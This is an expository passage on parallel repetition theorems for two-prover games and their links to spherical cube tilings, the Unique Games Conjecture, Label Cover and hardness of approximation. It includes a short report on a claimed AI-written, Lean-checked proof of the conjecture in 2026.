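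For n well above m², the provers split the copies into blocks, each containing a small constant times m² copies, and play each block separately. They win each block with constant probability, so the value of the repeated game is at least (1 − 1/(4m²))^(O(n)). Here ε = 1/(2m), so 1/(4m²) = ε². *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration* therefore proves a bound that is tight up to constants.

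No other strategy can do much better for smaller n. Feige, Kindler and O'Donnell (2007), in *Understanding Parallel Repetition Requires Understanding Foams*, had already proved an upper bound of 1 − (1/m)·Ω(√(n/log n)) for n up to about m². Their version of the game picks the same node or either neighbour with probability 1/3 each, which changes the value of one copy to 1 − 2/(3m) but makes no essential difference. They wanted to know whether the failure probability grows in proportion to n, and found that the answer depended on an open problem in geometry.

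### Walls, cubes and foams

With two copies, Alice's questions mark a point on an m-by-m grid that wraps around in both directions. With n copies, the grid has n dimensions, and Bob's point is at most one step from Alice's in each dimension. The question pairs on which the provers lose act as cuts between neighbouring points.

In a single ring, the provers need one cut to stop a route from going all the way round. In n dimensions, their cuts must block every route that winds around the grid an odd number of times in some direction, because the colours along such a route would contradict each other. Conversely, given any set of cuts that blocks all these routes, the provers can colour one point arbitrarily, and the rules fix the colours of all the points they can reach without crossing a cut. Feige and colleagues conclude that, when the grid has separate points for Alice and Bob, the value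 of the repeated game is exactly 1 minus the smallest fraction of connections that such cuts can contain.

If the provers put a fixed break in each ring, their cuts form n flat walls, one across each direction, which are the faces of a cube. Copies of other bodies, shifted by whole numbers in every direction, also fill space without gaps, and the surface of any such body blocks all routes around the wrapped grid. To turn a body into a strategy, Feige and colleagues place it over the grid at a random position and cut every connection that crosses its surface. If the surface area is A, the provers lose with probability at most a constant times A/m.

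The cube of volume 1 has surface area 2n, which gives a loss of order n/m. A tile with much less surface area would give the provers a better strategy. *Spherical Cubes*, a later account for general readers, explains that a strong parallel repetition theorem would therefore have implied that ordinary cubes are essentially the best such tiles. Oded Goldreich, commenting on Raz's paper, says that this surprising consequence had discouraged earlier authors from looking for a counterexample. They knew that any wall must have area at least √n. The wall has to block every straight line parallel to an axis, so its shadow on each of the n faces of the unit cube has area at least 1. These shadows have total area at least n, and each patch of wall of area 1 contributes at most √n to that total, so the wall needs area at least √n. Nobody knew of a tile with surface area close to this bound. In two dimensions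 the best tile is a slightly irregular hexagon with perimeter 3.864, against 4 for the square, and in high dimensions the best known tiles were only a few per cent better than the cube.

*Spherical Cubes and Rounding in High Dimensions* (Kindler, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2009) used ideas from Raz's strategy to construct a body of volume 1 that tiles n-dimensional space like a cube and has surface area at most 4π√n. In 10,000 dimensions this bound is about 1,257, compared with 20,000 for the cube. A ball of volume 1, which has the smallest surface area possible for that volume, has about 413. The bound is below the cube's surface area from 40 dimensions on.

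Their construction is a continuous version of the darts. It starts from a density on the unit cube, the product of 2·sin²(πxᵢ) over all coordinates, which is zero on every face and highest in the middle. Each step chooses a random shift and a random height, and defines a droplet as the region where the shifted density exceeds that height. All the points in the droplet that have no colour yet get the same colour, and the process repeats with a new shift and height. No droplet can wrap around the space, because the density is zero on the faces, so the boundaries between colours block every route around. The expected area of these boundaries is at most 2π√n, and the body's surface area is twice the area of the boundaries, since each piece of boundary has two sides.

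The same construction rounds points with real coordinates to whole-number points. If two people hold slightly different measurements of the same point, at distance ρ from each other, they round to different whole-number points with probability at most 2πρ, whatever the number of dimensions n. Rounding each coordinate separately makes this probability grow with √n.

Kindler and colleagues point out that a good tile gives a good strategy, but nobody has shown that every good strategy gives a tile. Raz's strategy happened to have a continuous counterpart.

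The saving depends on the provers knowing which question belongs to which copy of the game. Braverman and Minzer, in *Optimal tiling of the Euclidean space using symmetric bodies*, study a verifier that sends each prover the questions as an unordered set. For the odd cycle game, the failure probability then grows like n/(m·√(log n)), nearly in proportion to n. The corresponding tiles must be unchanged by any reordering of the coordinates, and their surface area is at least of order n/√(log n). Strong parallel repetition still fails in general for this kind of verifier. If the graph consists of many separate odd cycles, the copies will mostly involve different cycles, and the provers can use these to put the questions in a common order.

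### Where the square disappears

The general proof takes a square root to turn relative entropy into statistical distance. To keep the distance below ε, it has to keep the relative entropy below about ε², and this is where the extra factor of ε comes from. The odd cycle game shows that the loss is sometimes real. For free games, where the two questions are independent, the proof can stay with relative entropy all the way through. Barak, Rao and colleagues (2009), in *Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Free Projection Games*, prove that a free projection game of value 1 − ε, with ε below 1/2, satisfies

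val(Gⁿ) ≤ (1 − ε/9)^(n/33 − 1).

A simple lemma replaces the square-root bound on statistical distance. Let Q be the verifier's distribution of question pairs and P the distribution in one coordinate after the provers have won some others. If the relative entropy D(P‖Q) is at most δ, and some set of question pairs has probability at most δ under P, then it has probability at most 4δ under Q. The lemma is applied to the set of pairs on which the provers lose. If they lose 1% of the time under P and the relative entropy is 0.01, they lose at most 4% of the time under Q. Using the statistical distance, which is at most about 0.059 here, would only give a bound of about 7%.

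The relative entropy per copy can therefore be of order ε instead of ε², and the total over n copies can be of order εn. As in Rao's proof, each step adds an amount of order ε to this total, so the number of steps can be proportional to n. In free games that are not projection games, each step also adds an amount of order ℓ, the answer length. The same argument then gives (1 − ε²)^(Ω(n/ℓ)), which is still better than the bound for general games, where ε³ replaces ε².

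When the questions are independent, the provers don't need correlated sampling, whose errors are measured in statistical distance. Once the questions and answers in the won copies are fixed, Alice's remaining questions are independent of Bob's. The provers can agree on the fixed questions and answers in advance because these don't have to depend on both real questions. Each prover can then sample their own missing questions alone.

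For ε = 0.01, the formula falls below 1/2 at about 20,600 copies, compared with 110,000 for the best general formula for projection games. For ε = 0.001, the numbers are about 206,000 and 11 million.

The verifier need not draw the questions independently if its question pairs form an expander, a graph on which a random walk mixes quickly. Before Dinur and Steurer proved their bound for expanding games, Raz and Rosen (2010), in *A Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Projection Games on Expanders*, proved a bound of (1 − ε)^(Ω(c(λ)·n)) for projection games whose question pairs are the edges of an expander, each equally likely. Here λ is the spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the walk mixes faster, and c(λ) is a polynomial in λ. Independent questions are the extreme case, where the walk mixes in a single step. Raz and Rosen build on Raz's original proof because Holenstein's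 would reintroduce the square root.

Their main lemma compares two distributions P and Q on the edges of an expander. Suppose that, given an average question to either prover, the other prover's question has nearly the same distribution under P as under Q. Then no sizeable set of edges can be much more likely under Q than under P. The proof gives a constant factor of 10⁶·(1/λ)·log(2/λ).

On a ring, this kind of local agreement guarantees very little. Raz's weights barely change from one edge to the next, except on the few edges nearest Alice's question, where the probabilities are tiny. Yet on a ring of 1,001 nodes, the weights on the near and far sides differ by a factor of about 250,000. Such small changes can add up to a large difference only over a long distance, and distances in an expander are short. The odd cycle's spectral gap is only about π²/m², so it shrinks towards zero as the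 ring gets longer and Raz's provers gain more.

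## Parallel repetition and the Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that no efficient algorithm can tell a unique game that the provers almost always win from one that they almost always lose. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) states the conjecture as follows. For every ε > 0 there is a number r such that it is NP-hard to decide whether a unique game with at most r possible answers per prover has value at least 1 − ε or at most ε, given that one of the two holds. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

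If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, then for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, a simple semidefinite program (a kind of optimisation over vectors) gives the best approximation ratio any efficient algorithm can achieve. For Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, that ratio is about 0.878.

The conjecture has 1 − ε in place of 1 because unique games of value 1 are easy to recognise. A guess for Alice's answer to one question determines Bob's answer to every question that can accompany it. Those answers determine more of Alice's, and so on through that connected part of the game. Each part requires at most r guesses, and the value is 1 if every part has a guess that leads to no contradiction. This method can fail when even a few constraints are violated, because a single violated constraint can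 make all the answers deduced from it wrong.

As ε shrinks, r must grow. When the value is at least 1 − ε, an algorithm by Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev finds a strategy that loses with probability O(√(ε·log r)). If r were fixed, the algorithm would distinguish the two cases for small enough ε.

### Starting from Max-Cut

Parallel repetition looks like a natural way to reach a gap this wide. The plan would be to prove that a narrow gap is hard to detect and then widen it by repetition. Repeating a unique game gives another unique game, because each list of answers from one prover determines the other's list. The number of answers grows from r to rⁿ, but the conjecture allows this as long as n depends only on ε.

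The plan was to get the narrow gap from Max-Cut. Any graph gives a unique game with the same rules as the odd cycle game, except that the players answer with a side of the cut instead of a colour. The verifier picks a random edge, sends Alice one of its ends, and sends Bob either the same end or the other one with equal probability.

If the best cut misses a fraction μ of the edges, the value of the game is 1 − μ/2. Provers who both answer from the best cut lose only when the verifier asks about the two ends of a missed edge, which happens with probability μ/2. They can't do better by using two different cuts. Suppose Alice's cut misses an edge, so that she puts its ends u and v on the same side. If Bob puts v on that side too, the provers fail the edge check with Alice answering for u and Bob for v. If he puts v on the other side, they fail the same-node check at v. The failure probabilities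 of the two checks therefore add up to at least μ, and since the verifier makes each kind of check half the time, the provers lose with probability at least μ/2.

Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell had proved that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, then for small δ it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a cut containing at least a 1 − δ fraction of the edges from graphs in which every cut contains at most a 1 − C√δ fraction, where C = 2/π. The plan was to prove the converse by parallel repetition, so that researchers could try to prove the conjecture by proving this Max-Cut hardness directly. Raz describes this as one of the main directions suggested for proving the conjecture. Feige, Kindler and O'Donnell proposed the approach and listed strong parallel repetition as an open problem. Safra and Schwartz conjectured in a 2007 manuscript that strong parallel repetition holds for certain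 special cases.

### Two gaps, two exponents

Here, a graph is good if some cut contains at least a 1 − δ fraction of its edges, and bad if every cut contains at most a 1 − C√δ fraction. The unrepeated game has value at least 1 − δ/2 on a good graph and at most 1 − C√δ/2 on a bad one.

Suppose first that a strong bound held, so that n copies of a game of value 1 − ε had value at most (1 − ε)^(cn) for some constant c. Take n = K/√δ.

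- On a good graph, provers who play each copy separately lose at least one copy with probability at most nδ/2 = K√δ/2.
- On a bad graph, the provers win every copy with probability at most (1 − C√δ/2)^(cK/√δ), which is at most e^(−cCK/2).

We can make the second number as small as we like by choosing K large, and then make the first number small by choosing δ small enough. This gives exactly the gap in Khot's conjecture.

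The squared bound shows only that the provers' chance of winning on a bad graph is at most (1 − C²δ/4)^(cn), or about e^(−cC²δn/4). On a good graph, playing each copy separately guarantees them a chance of about e^(−δn/2). Both expressions depend on δ and n only through δn. The bound for bad graphs is close to 1 when δn is small, and any δn large enough to bring it near 0 also brings the guarantee for good graphs near 0.

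The next table takes c = 1 and chooses n so that the bound for bad graphs falls to 1%.

| δ | Copies under a strong bound | Guarantee on good graphs | Copies under the squared bound | Guarantee on good graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | about 1,450 | 93% | about 450,000 | 1 in 7 billion |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 14,500 | 99.3% | about 45 million | 1 in 7 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 145,000 | 99.93% | about 4.5 billion | 1 in 7 billion |

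Any exponent below 2 would have been enough. With exponent 1.9, for example, the number of copies needed is proportional to 1/δ^0.95, so the chance of losing on a good graph is proportional to δ^0.05, which still goes to 0, though very slowly. Starting from a wider Max-Cut gap is also impossible. With two possible answers, the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues finds a strategy that loses at most of order √δ whenever the game's value is at least 1 − δ. A square-root gap is therefore the widest that could be hard for Max-Cut, and the square in Rao's bound exactly cancels the square root.

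The odd cycle game is a Max-Cut game, so Raz's strategy for it shows that no stronger parallel repetition theorem for all Max-Cut games can make the plan work. His result left open the possibility that odd cycles are an exception and that repetition lowers the value faster on the graphs that matter for hardness.

### A value made of vectors

Barak and colleagues showed that the semidefinite value of every unique game controls its repeated value. The semidefinite value comes from a relaxation that lets the provers answer with vectors instead of definite answers. Each question u gets one vector uᵢ for every possible answer i. A question's vectors are perpendicular to each other, and their squared lengths add up to 1. If the rule for a question pair (u, v) matches answer i with answer π(i), the pair scores the sum over i of the inner products ⟨uᵢ, v_π(i)⟩. The semidefinite value, sdpval(G),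 is the highest average score over all choices of such vectors.

An ordinary strategy is a special case in which the vector for the chosen answer is one fixed unit vector and the vectors for all other answers are zero, so sdpval(G) is never below val(G). Unlike val(G), sdpval(G) can be computed efficiently to any desired precision. An argument of Feige and Lovász shows that sdpval(Gⁿ) = sdpval(G)ⁿ.

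For one-bit answers, this amounts to giving each question a single unit vector. A check that two answers differ then scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. On an odd ring of m nodes, suppose each vector is turned from the one before it by 180/m degrees less than a half turn, so that after m steps the vectors return to where they started. This spreads the conflict evenly over all the edges, while the best colouring puts it all on one. The loss on each edge is roughly proportional to the square of the shortfall from a half turn, so the overall loss is about 1.2/m², compared with 1/(2m) for the best colouring. For 1,001 nodes that is 0.0000012 against 0.0005.

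Suppose sdpval(G) is at least 1 − δ. Barak and colleagues prove that a unique game with k possible answers satisfies

val(Gⁿ) ≥ 1 − O(√(nδ·log(k/δ))),

and that an XOR game satisfies val(Gⁿ) ≥ 1 − 4√(nδ).

*Rounding Parallel Repetitions of Unique Games* generalises Raz's strategy. Instead of drawing breaks in the ring, each prover draws a random high-dimensional vector from a distribution defined by the vectors for its questions, and uses it to determine its answers. Question pairs whose vectors nearly match produce nearly identical distributions, so the probability of losing still grows as √n, where n is the number of repetitions.

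With more than 1/δ copies, the provers can split them into blocks and play each block separately. Since val(Gⁿ) is also at most sdpval(G)ⁿ, the repeated value of a unique game with semidefinite value 1 − δ is (1 − δ)ⁿ, up to factors in the exponent that are logarithmic in k and 1/δ. For XOR games, the exponent is off by at most a constant factor, and the nth root of the repeated value tends to a number between 1 − 2δ and 1 − δ as n grows. For the CHSH game, Barak and colleagues place this number between 0.809 and 0.854. The best two-copy strategy gives √(10/16), or about 0.79 per copy.

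### Why hard games repeat badly

The semidefinite value of every good graph's game is at least 1 − δ/2. If every bad graph had a noticeably lower semidefinite value, a polynomial-time algorithm could tell the two kinds apart by computing it. So if the Max-Cut gap problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, some bad graphs must have a semidefinite value of about 1 − δ/2 even though their true value is at most 1 − C√δ/2, and repetition works badly on exactly these graphs.

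For δ = 10⁻⁸ and the 145,000 copies from the table, a strong bound would limit provers on a bad graph to a 1% chance of winning. But if the bad graph has this semidefinite value, the theorem for XOR games implies that their chance is at least 89%. In the long run their chance falls no faster than about (1 − δ)ⁿ, while provers on a good graph can win with probability at least (1 − δ/2)ⁿ. When (1 − δ)ⁿ reaches 1%, (1 − δ/2)ⁿ is 10%.

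The same reasoning applies to any unique game whose value is far from its semidefinite value. Barak and colleagues point out that their theorem, combined with the bound of Feige and Lovász, implies that strong parallel repetition fails for exactly these unique games.

Parallel repetition might still lead to the conjecture if it starts from unique games with larger answer sets. Some unique games built from a construction by Khot and Vishnoi have semidefinite value 1 − δ, yet their repeated value falls as fast as (1 − δ·log k)^Ω(n). If it were NP-hard to tell value 1 − δ from value 1 − C√(δ·log k) for arbitrarily large k, Rao's bound would widen this gap to one between values near 1 and values near 0. With n = K/(δ·log k) copies, provers in the good case would lose with probability at most K/log k. But this approach first needs a hardness proof for unique games with many answers, so it lacks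 the simplicity that made Max-Cut attractive.

### The 2-to-2 games theorem

The first large step towards the conjecture came from work on 2-to-2 games. In such a game, each prover's possible answers are sorted into pairs, and the verifier accepts if Alice's answer lies in the pair that matches Bob's. Each answer has two acceptable partners, rather than one as in a unique game. In four papers completed in 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, joined on two of them by Irit Dinur and Guy Kindler, proved that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to tell 2-to-2 games of value at least 1 − ε from those of value at most ε, provided the number of possible answers is large enough.

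This also gives a result about unique games, because each matched set of two answers for Alice and two for Bob can be paired off one to one in two ways. The verifier can choose between them by a secret coin toss, so a pair of answers that was acceptable before now passes half the time. It is therefore NP-hard to tell unique games of value about 1/2 from those of value at most ε. Khot's conjecture is the same statement with 1 − ε in place of 1/2. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reported that Boaz Barak, who had doubted the conjecture, called the work "very strong evidence" that it is true.

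Parallel repetition alone could not have produced the 2-to-2 games theorem, because repeating a 2-to-2 game n times leaves Alice 2ⁿ acceptable answers for each of Bob's. The proof uses repetition only in its first stage, which Fei and colleagues describe as a game about systems of linear equations modulo 2, each on three variables. The verifier sends Alice k random equations. For each equation, it usually sends Bob all three variables, but occasionally only one. Repetition makes the game's value very small when no assignment satisfies much more than half the equations, but the repeated game is very far from 2-to-2.

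The second stage replaces the long answers with pieces of a code. A full assignment can be treated as a linear function on a large space, and the verifier asks only for its values on a small subspace. Suppose Alice's subspace contains Bob's and has one more dimension. A linear function on Bob's subspace then extends to Alice's in exactly two ways, since its value in the new direction can be 0 or 1. The difficult part was to prove, in a weaker sense than usual, that provers whose answers often agree must be using something close to a linear function on the large space. The usual version is false, and the weaker one comes from the geometry of the graph of subspaces, called the Grassmann graph.

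The starting equations can only be almost satisfiable, so the theorem does not cover games of value exactly 1. Fei and colleagues start from quadratic equations instead and prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish 4-to-1 games of value 1 from those of value at most ε. It follows that colouring a 3-colourable graph with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard, which was previously known only for up to five colours.

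### A claimed proof

According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Minzer's group rushed out a first version of the 4-to-1 paper in September 2026 because of rumours that OpenAI had a proof of the full conjecture. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI system, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

The claim comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that he was "pretty sure" the proof was right, but that apparently no human had yet understood it. He passed on the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper almost unreadable and described its central device as a new, recursively built code with a noise test.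 She also noted that the release proves hardness results for Max-Cut and other constraint problems without relying on the conjecture.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 of the release's problem families, describes the new ingredient as a gadget with a large hidden alphabet. Its random noise rarely changes an honest prover's answer but exposes the linear strategies that cheating provers could use. The gadget is designed so that an existing theorem, which grew out of the work on 2-to-2 games, applies without change. Xie did not compile the Lean files, and none of the manuscripts had gone through peer review. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired fourteen the day after the release because of sign errors. Xie's 11 October list still included the unique games proof as formalised.

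A computer check, if others reproduce it, would leave little doubt about the proof's logic, but people have to confirm that the formal statement matches Khot's conjecture. Other complexity theorists were still cautious in October. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) relies on the hardness of unique games and labels it a conjecture. Fei and colleagues still call the gap between 1/2 and ε the best evidence for it.

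If the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture holds, the theorem of Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell implies that the Max-Cut gap between 1 − δ and 1 − C√δ is NP-hard. Parallel repetition still could not amplify that gap into the one the conjecture asserts for unique games, because the results of Raz and of Barak and colleagues hold whether or not the conjecture is true.

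## Label Cover and hardness of approximation

Khot's conjecture concerns a gap in unique games between values near 1 and values near 0. The corresponding result for projection games is a theorem, with values of exactly 1 instead of near 1, and parallel repetition is the standard way to prove it. Label Cover is the problem of estimating the value of a projection game, given a list of its questions and constraints. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (Harsha and Charikar, 2010) presents Label Cover as the usual starting point for proofs that other problems are hard to approximate.

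Suppose it is NP-hard to tell games of value 1 from games of value at most δ. Then, unless P = NP, this gap rules out any efficient algorithm that always finds a strategy winning more than δ times as often as the best one, because such an algorithm would tell the two kinds of game apart.

### A proof that needs only a few glances

The gap comes from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of the early 1990s. In its original form, the theorem states that one can write the proof of any true statement in an NP problem so that a verifier needs to read only a constant number of its bits. The verifier picks these bits using a number of coin tosses proportional to the logarithm of the statement's length. It always accepts a correct proof of a true statement and accepts any purported proof of a false one with probability at most 1/2.

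Braverman and Minzer give the equivalent statement about games. An efficient procedure turns any formula made of three-variable clauses into a two-prover game with polynomially many questions and a constant number of answers. If the formula is satisfiable, the game has value 1, and otherwise its value is at most 0.99. Raz states the theorem for projection games with 0.9 in place of 0.99. The choice of constant is unimportant, because a constant number of parallel copies lowers the bound from 0.99 to 0.9.

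The first form implies the second. Since the verifier tosses so few coins, it has only polynomially many possible checks. Each check involves a constant number of bits, so it can be written with extra variables as M three-variable clauses, where M is a constant. The clauses of all the checks together make one formula. A correct proof of a true statement satisfies every clause. If the statement is false, every assignment fails at least half the checks and violates at least one clause in each, so it violates at least a fraction 1/(2M) of the clauses. It is therefore NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction c of the clauses, for some constant c below 1.

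The verifier turns this formula into the clause–variable game described earlier, in which Bob must satisfy a random clause and Alice must agree with him on one of its variables.

Alice's answers define an assignment to all the variables. Suppose it satisfies a fraction s of the clauses. On those clauses Bob can copy the assignment and always win. On a violated clause he has to change at least one value. Only one of the eight settings of three variables makes a clause false, so changing one value is enough, and he then agrees with Alice on two variables out of three. The provers' best chance with this assignment is s + (2/3)(1 − s). If c is the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment satisfies, then

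val(G) = (2 + c)/3 = 1 − (1 − c)/3.

When the provers play optimally, their chance of losing is a third of the smallest fraction of clauses that an assignment can violate. For example, take the eight clauses that contain each of three variables or its negation. Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so c = 7/8. The best strategy loses on one of the 24 equally likely question pairs, and 1/24 is a third of 1/8.

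No formula gives a lower value than this one. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so some assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses, and the value of a clause–variable game is at least 23/24, or about 0.958. The gap from one copy of the game is therefore at most 1/24.

The clause-variable game is a projection game but not a unique game, because several of Bob's answers can be consistent with the same answer from Alice. If the clause is "u or v or w" and the verifier asks Alice about u, four of Bob's seven possible answers are consistent with her answering 1 and three with her answering 0.

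### What k copies cost

In the k-fold parallel repetition, Bob receives k clauses and Alice receives k variables, one from each clause. If the formula is satisfiable, provers who know a satisfying assignment still win every copy, so the value stays 1. Otherwise, the value falls exponentially in k.

Suppose c is 0.9, so one copy has value 29/30. The value of k copies is at least (29/30)^k, so it takes at least 136 copies to bring the value below 1%. Dinur and Steurer's bound for projection games guarantees a value below 1% at about 64,000 copies. The next table shows how the game grows if the formula has 1,000 clauses and 600 variables, with each variable appearing in five clauses.

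| Copies | Bob's possible answers (7^k) | Alice's possible answers (2^k) | Bob's possible questions | Alice's possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 2 | 49 | 4 | 1 million | 360,000 |
| 136 | about 10^115 | about 10^41 | 10^408 | about 10^378 |
| 64,114 | about 10^54,000 | about 10^19,000 | about 10^192,000 | about 10^178,000 |

These numbers are far beyond any computer, but they are polynomial in the length of the formula. A formula with m clauses gives m^k questions for Bob, where k depends only on the value needed, and the number of answers does not depend on m. So for every constant δ > 0 there is a fixed number of answers for which it is NP-hard to tell projection games of value 1 from those of value at most δ. Other constructions reach the same gap with fewer questions.

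Dinur and Steurer also show how to avoid their general bound. Half the time, the verifier sends Alice a dummy question on which the provers always win. This raises the game's value from 1 − ε to 1 − ε/2, but it also makes the game expanding, so its value under repetition falls at the faster rate (1 − Ω(ε))^k. A number of copies proportional to log(1/δ)/ε then brings the value down to δ.

A smaller δ requires more answers. Suppose that in a projection game, as in the clause–variable game, Bob always has some answer the verifier could accept. If Alice picks one of her L possible answers at random, she matches the one Bob's answer requires with probability 1/L, so the value of the game is at least 1/L. With repetition, the number of answers is a fixed power of 1/δ, which is reasonably close to this limit. Dinur and Steurer leave open the best possible trade-off between δ and the number of answers.

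### Three bits in place of two long answers

A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses of any such formula on average. If P ≠ NP, the PCP theorem alone shows only that no efficient algorithm always comes within some constant factor of the best assignment, and for years the known factors were very close to 1. *Some optimal inapproximability results* (Håstad, 2002) lists the earlier factors: 94/93 (under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP), then 66/65, then nearly 80/77. Håstad raised the factor to nearly 8/7, and it cannot go above 8/7 because a random assignment achieves that.

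Håstad's central result is about systems of equations modulo 2 with three variables each, such as x + y + z = 1. For any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies at least a 1 − ε fraction of the equations from systems in which no assignment satisfies more than a 1/2 + ε fraction. A random assignment satisfies half the equations on average, so no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing unless P = NP. The result does not extend to systems whose equations can all be satisfied at once, because Gaussian elimination solves those quickly.

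The reduction starts from the repeated clause–variable game and replaces each prover's long answer with a table of bits called the long code. The table has one bit for every possible yes-or-no property of the answers, recording whether the chosen answer has it, so a question with L possible answers needs 2^L bits. With one copy of the game, Alice's table for a question has 4 bits and Bob's has 128. With two copies, they have 16 and about 563 trillion. Each of these bits becomes a variable in the system of equations, so an assignment to the variables fills in all the tables, which may or may not be valid long codes.

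The equations come from a test that reads three bits.

1. Draw a question pair as the verifier in the repeated game would. Let π be the rule that turns Bob's answer into the one it requires from Alice.
2. Pick a random property f of Alice's answers and a random property g of Bob's. Write f(a) = 1 if the answer a has the property and 0 if it does not.
3. Define a third property h by h(b) = f(π(b)) + g(b) modulo 2, then flip h(b) with a small probability η, separately for each answer b.
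4. Look up f in Alice's table and g and h in Bob's, and accept if the three bits have an even sum.

Each possible run of the test is one equation in three variables, weighted by the run's probability, so the weighted fraction of equations an assignment satisfies is the probability that its tables pass. If the tables correctly encode winning answers, with a = π(b), the bits f(a), g(b) and h(b) cancel unless the test flipped h(b). The tables therefore pass with probability 1 − η.

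The test as described is flawed because tables filled entirely with zeros always pass. Håstad fixes this by storing only one bit for each pair of opposite properties. The verifier flips that bit to read the value of the other property, which puts a 1 on the right-hand side of some equations. A second convention for reading Bob's tables excludes answers that violate his clauses.

The random flips catch a different kind of cheating, in which a prover fills the table with the sum, modulo 2, of the long codes of a large set of answers. Without the flips, such tables can pass every time, although they do not single out any answer. With η = 0.01, honest tables pass 99% of the time, but if Bob's table combines 100 answers, the flips lower the pass rate to at most about 57%.

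### Turning tables back into answers

To prove that a good assignment must come from a good strategy, Håstad uses Fourier analysis. Any table, with its bits written as +1 and −1, is a weighted sum of these combined codes, one for each set of answers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Write A(S) and B(T) for the weights in Alice's and Bob's tables. If the tables pass with probability (1 + δ)/2, then δ is the average over question pairs of

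Σ A(T′) · B(T)² · (1 − 2η)^|T|,

where the sum runs over all sets T of Bob's answers, and T′ contains each answer of Alice's that an odd number of the answers in T require.

The last factor is tiny for large sets, so if δ is not small, a substantial part of the weight must lie on small sets T whose partners T′ also have weight in Alice's table. Each prover can then pick a set with probability equal to the set's squared weight and give a random answer from it. If Bob picks T and Alice picks T′, their answers match with probability at least 1/|T|. Håstad shows that this strategy wins the repeated game with probability at least 4ηδ².

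The repeated game must have a very low value for this argument to work. With η = δ = 0.01, tables that pass more than 50.5% of the time yield a strategy that wins at least four times in a million. This would not be a contradiction in a single clause–variable game, where the provers can always win 23 times in 24. But if the game's value is below four in a million, no such tables exist, so no assignment satisfies more than 50.5% of the equations. For the formula with c = 0.9, getting the value this low takes at least 367 copies, and Dinur and Steurer's bound guarantees it at about 173,000. Even with 367 copies, each of Alice's tables has 2^(2^367) bits. That size is still a constant, so for a formula with m clauses the number of equations is m^k times a number that depends only on k.

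The hardness result for clauses follows from the one for equations. Each equation rules out four of the eight settings of its variables, so four clauses, each excluding one of these settings, can replace it. An assignment that satisfies the equation satisfies all four clauses, and one that violates the equation violates exactly one clause. An assignment that satisfies only about half the equations violates about 1/8 of the clauses. It is therefore NP-hard to tell formulas that are almost satisfiable from those in which at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses can hold.

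### Covering points with sets

Proving hardness of approximation for set cover requires a game value that shrinks as the input grows. The input to set cover is N points and a collection of sets, and the task is to cover all the points with as few of the sets as possible. A greedy algorithm always takes the set that covers the most uncovered points. If K sets can cover everything, each step covers at least 1/K of the remaining points, so K·ln N steps, rounded up, are enough. The greedy cover is therefore at most about ln N times as large as the smallest one.

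Feige showed that this is essentially optimal, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. *Tight Bounds on Subexponential Time Approximation of Set Cover and Related Problems* (2020) points out that every known proof that set cover is hard to approximate goes through Label Cover. Feige's proof uses a gadget, which is a set of points divided into D parts in many different ways. The D parts of a single division cover all the points, but parts from different divisions overlap as random sets would. With a million points and D = 10, each new part from a different division covers only about a tenth of the remaining points, so it takes around 130 parts to cover everything instead of 10.

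In the version that Dinur and Steurer use, each of Alice's questions has its own copy of the gadget. Each division represents one of her possible answers, and its D parts correspond to the D questions that Bob might receive alongside hers. There is one set for each pair of a question to Bob and an answer he could give. In every gadget where his question can occur, the set contains the part for that question, taken from the division for the answer Alice would need to give to win. If the provers can always win, we can cover everything with one set for each of Bob's questions by using his answers in a winning strategy, because in each gadget these sets contain all D parts of the same division.

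If the value is low but a small cover exists, then in many gadgets the cover must contain two parts of the same division, so two of Bob's answers require the same answer from Alice. If Bob picks at random from the cover's sets for each of his questions, such agreements occur with probability of order 1/(log n)², where n is the size of the game. The reduction is sound only if the game is too hard for agreements to occur this often. Moshkovitz showed how to convert an ordinary projection game into a suitable one, provided its value is below a small constant times 1/(log n)⁴. With D = 100, the smallest cover is then about 0.95·ln N times larger than it would be if the provers could always win.

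### From log log n copies to a constant number

A constant number of copies of the clause–variable game has constant value, but Feige's reduction to set cover needs a value as low as a power of 1/log n. Each copy multiplies the bound on the value by a constant factor, so the reduction uses a number of copies proportional to log log n. Although log log n grows very slowly (with natural logarithms, it is 2.6 for n = 10⁶ and 5.4 for n = 10¹⁰⁰), the resulting game has size about n^(log log n), which is larger than any polynomial. The reduction therefore does not quite run in polynomial time, so it shows that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates set cover within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n unless every problem in NP can be solved in time n^(O(log log n)).

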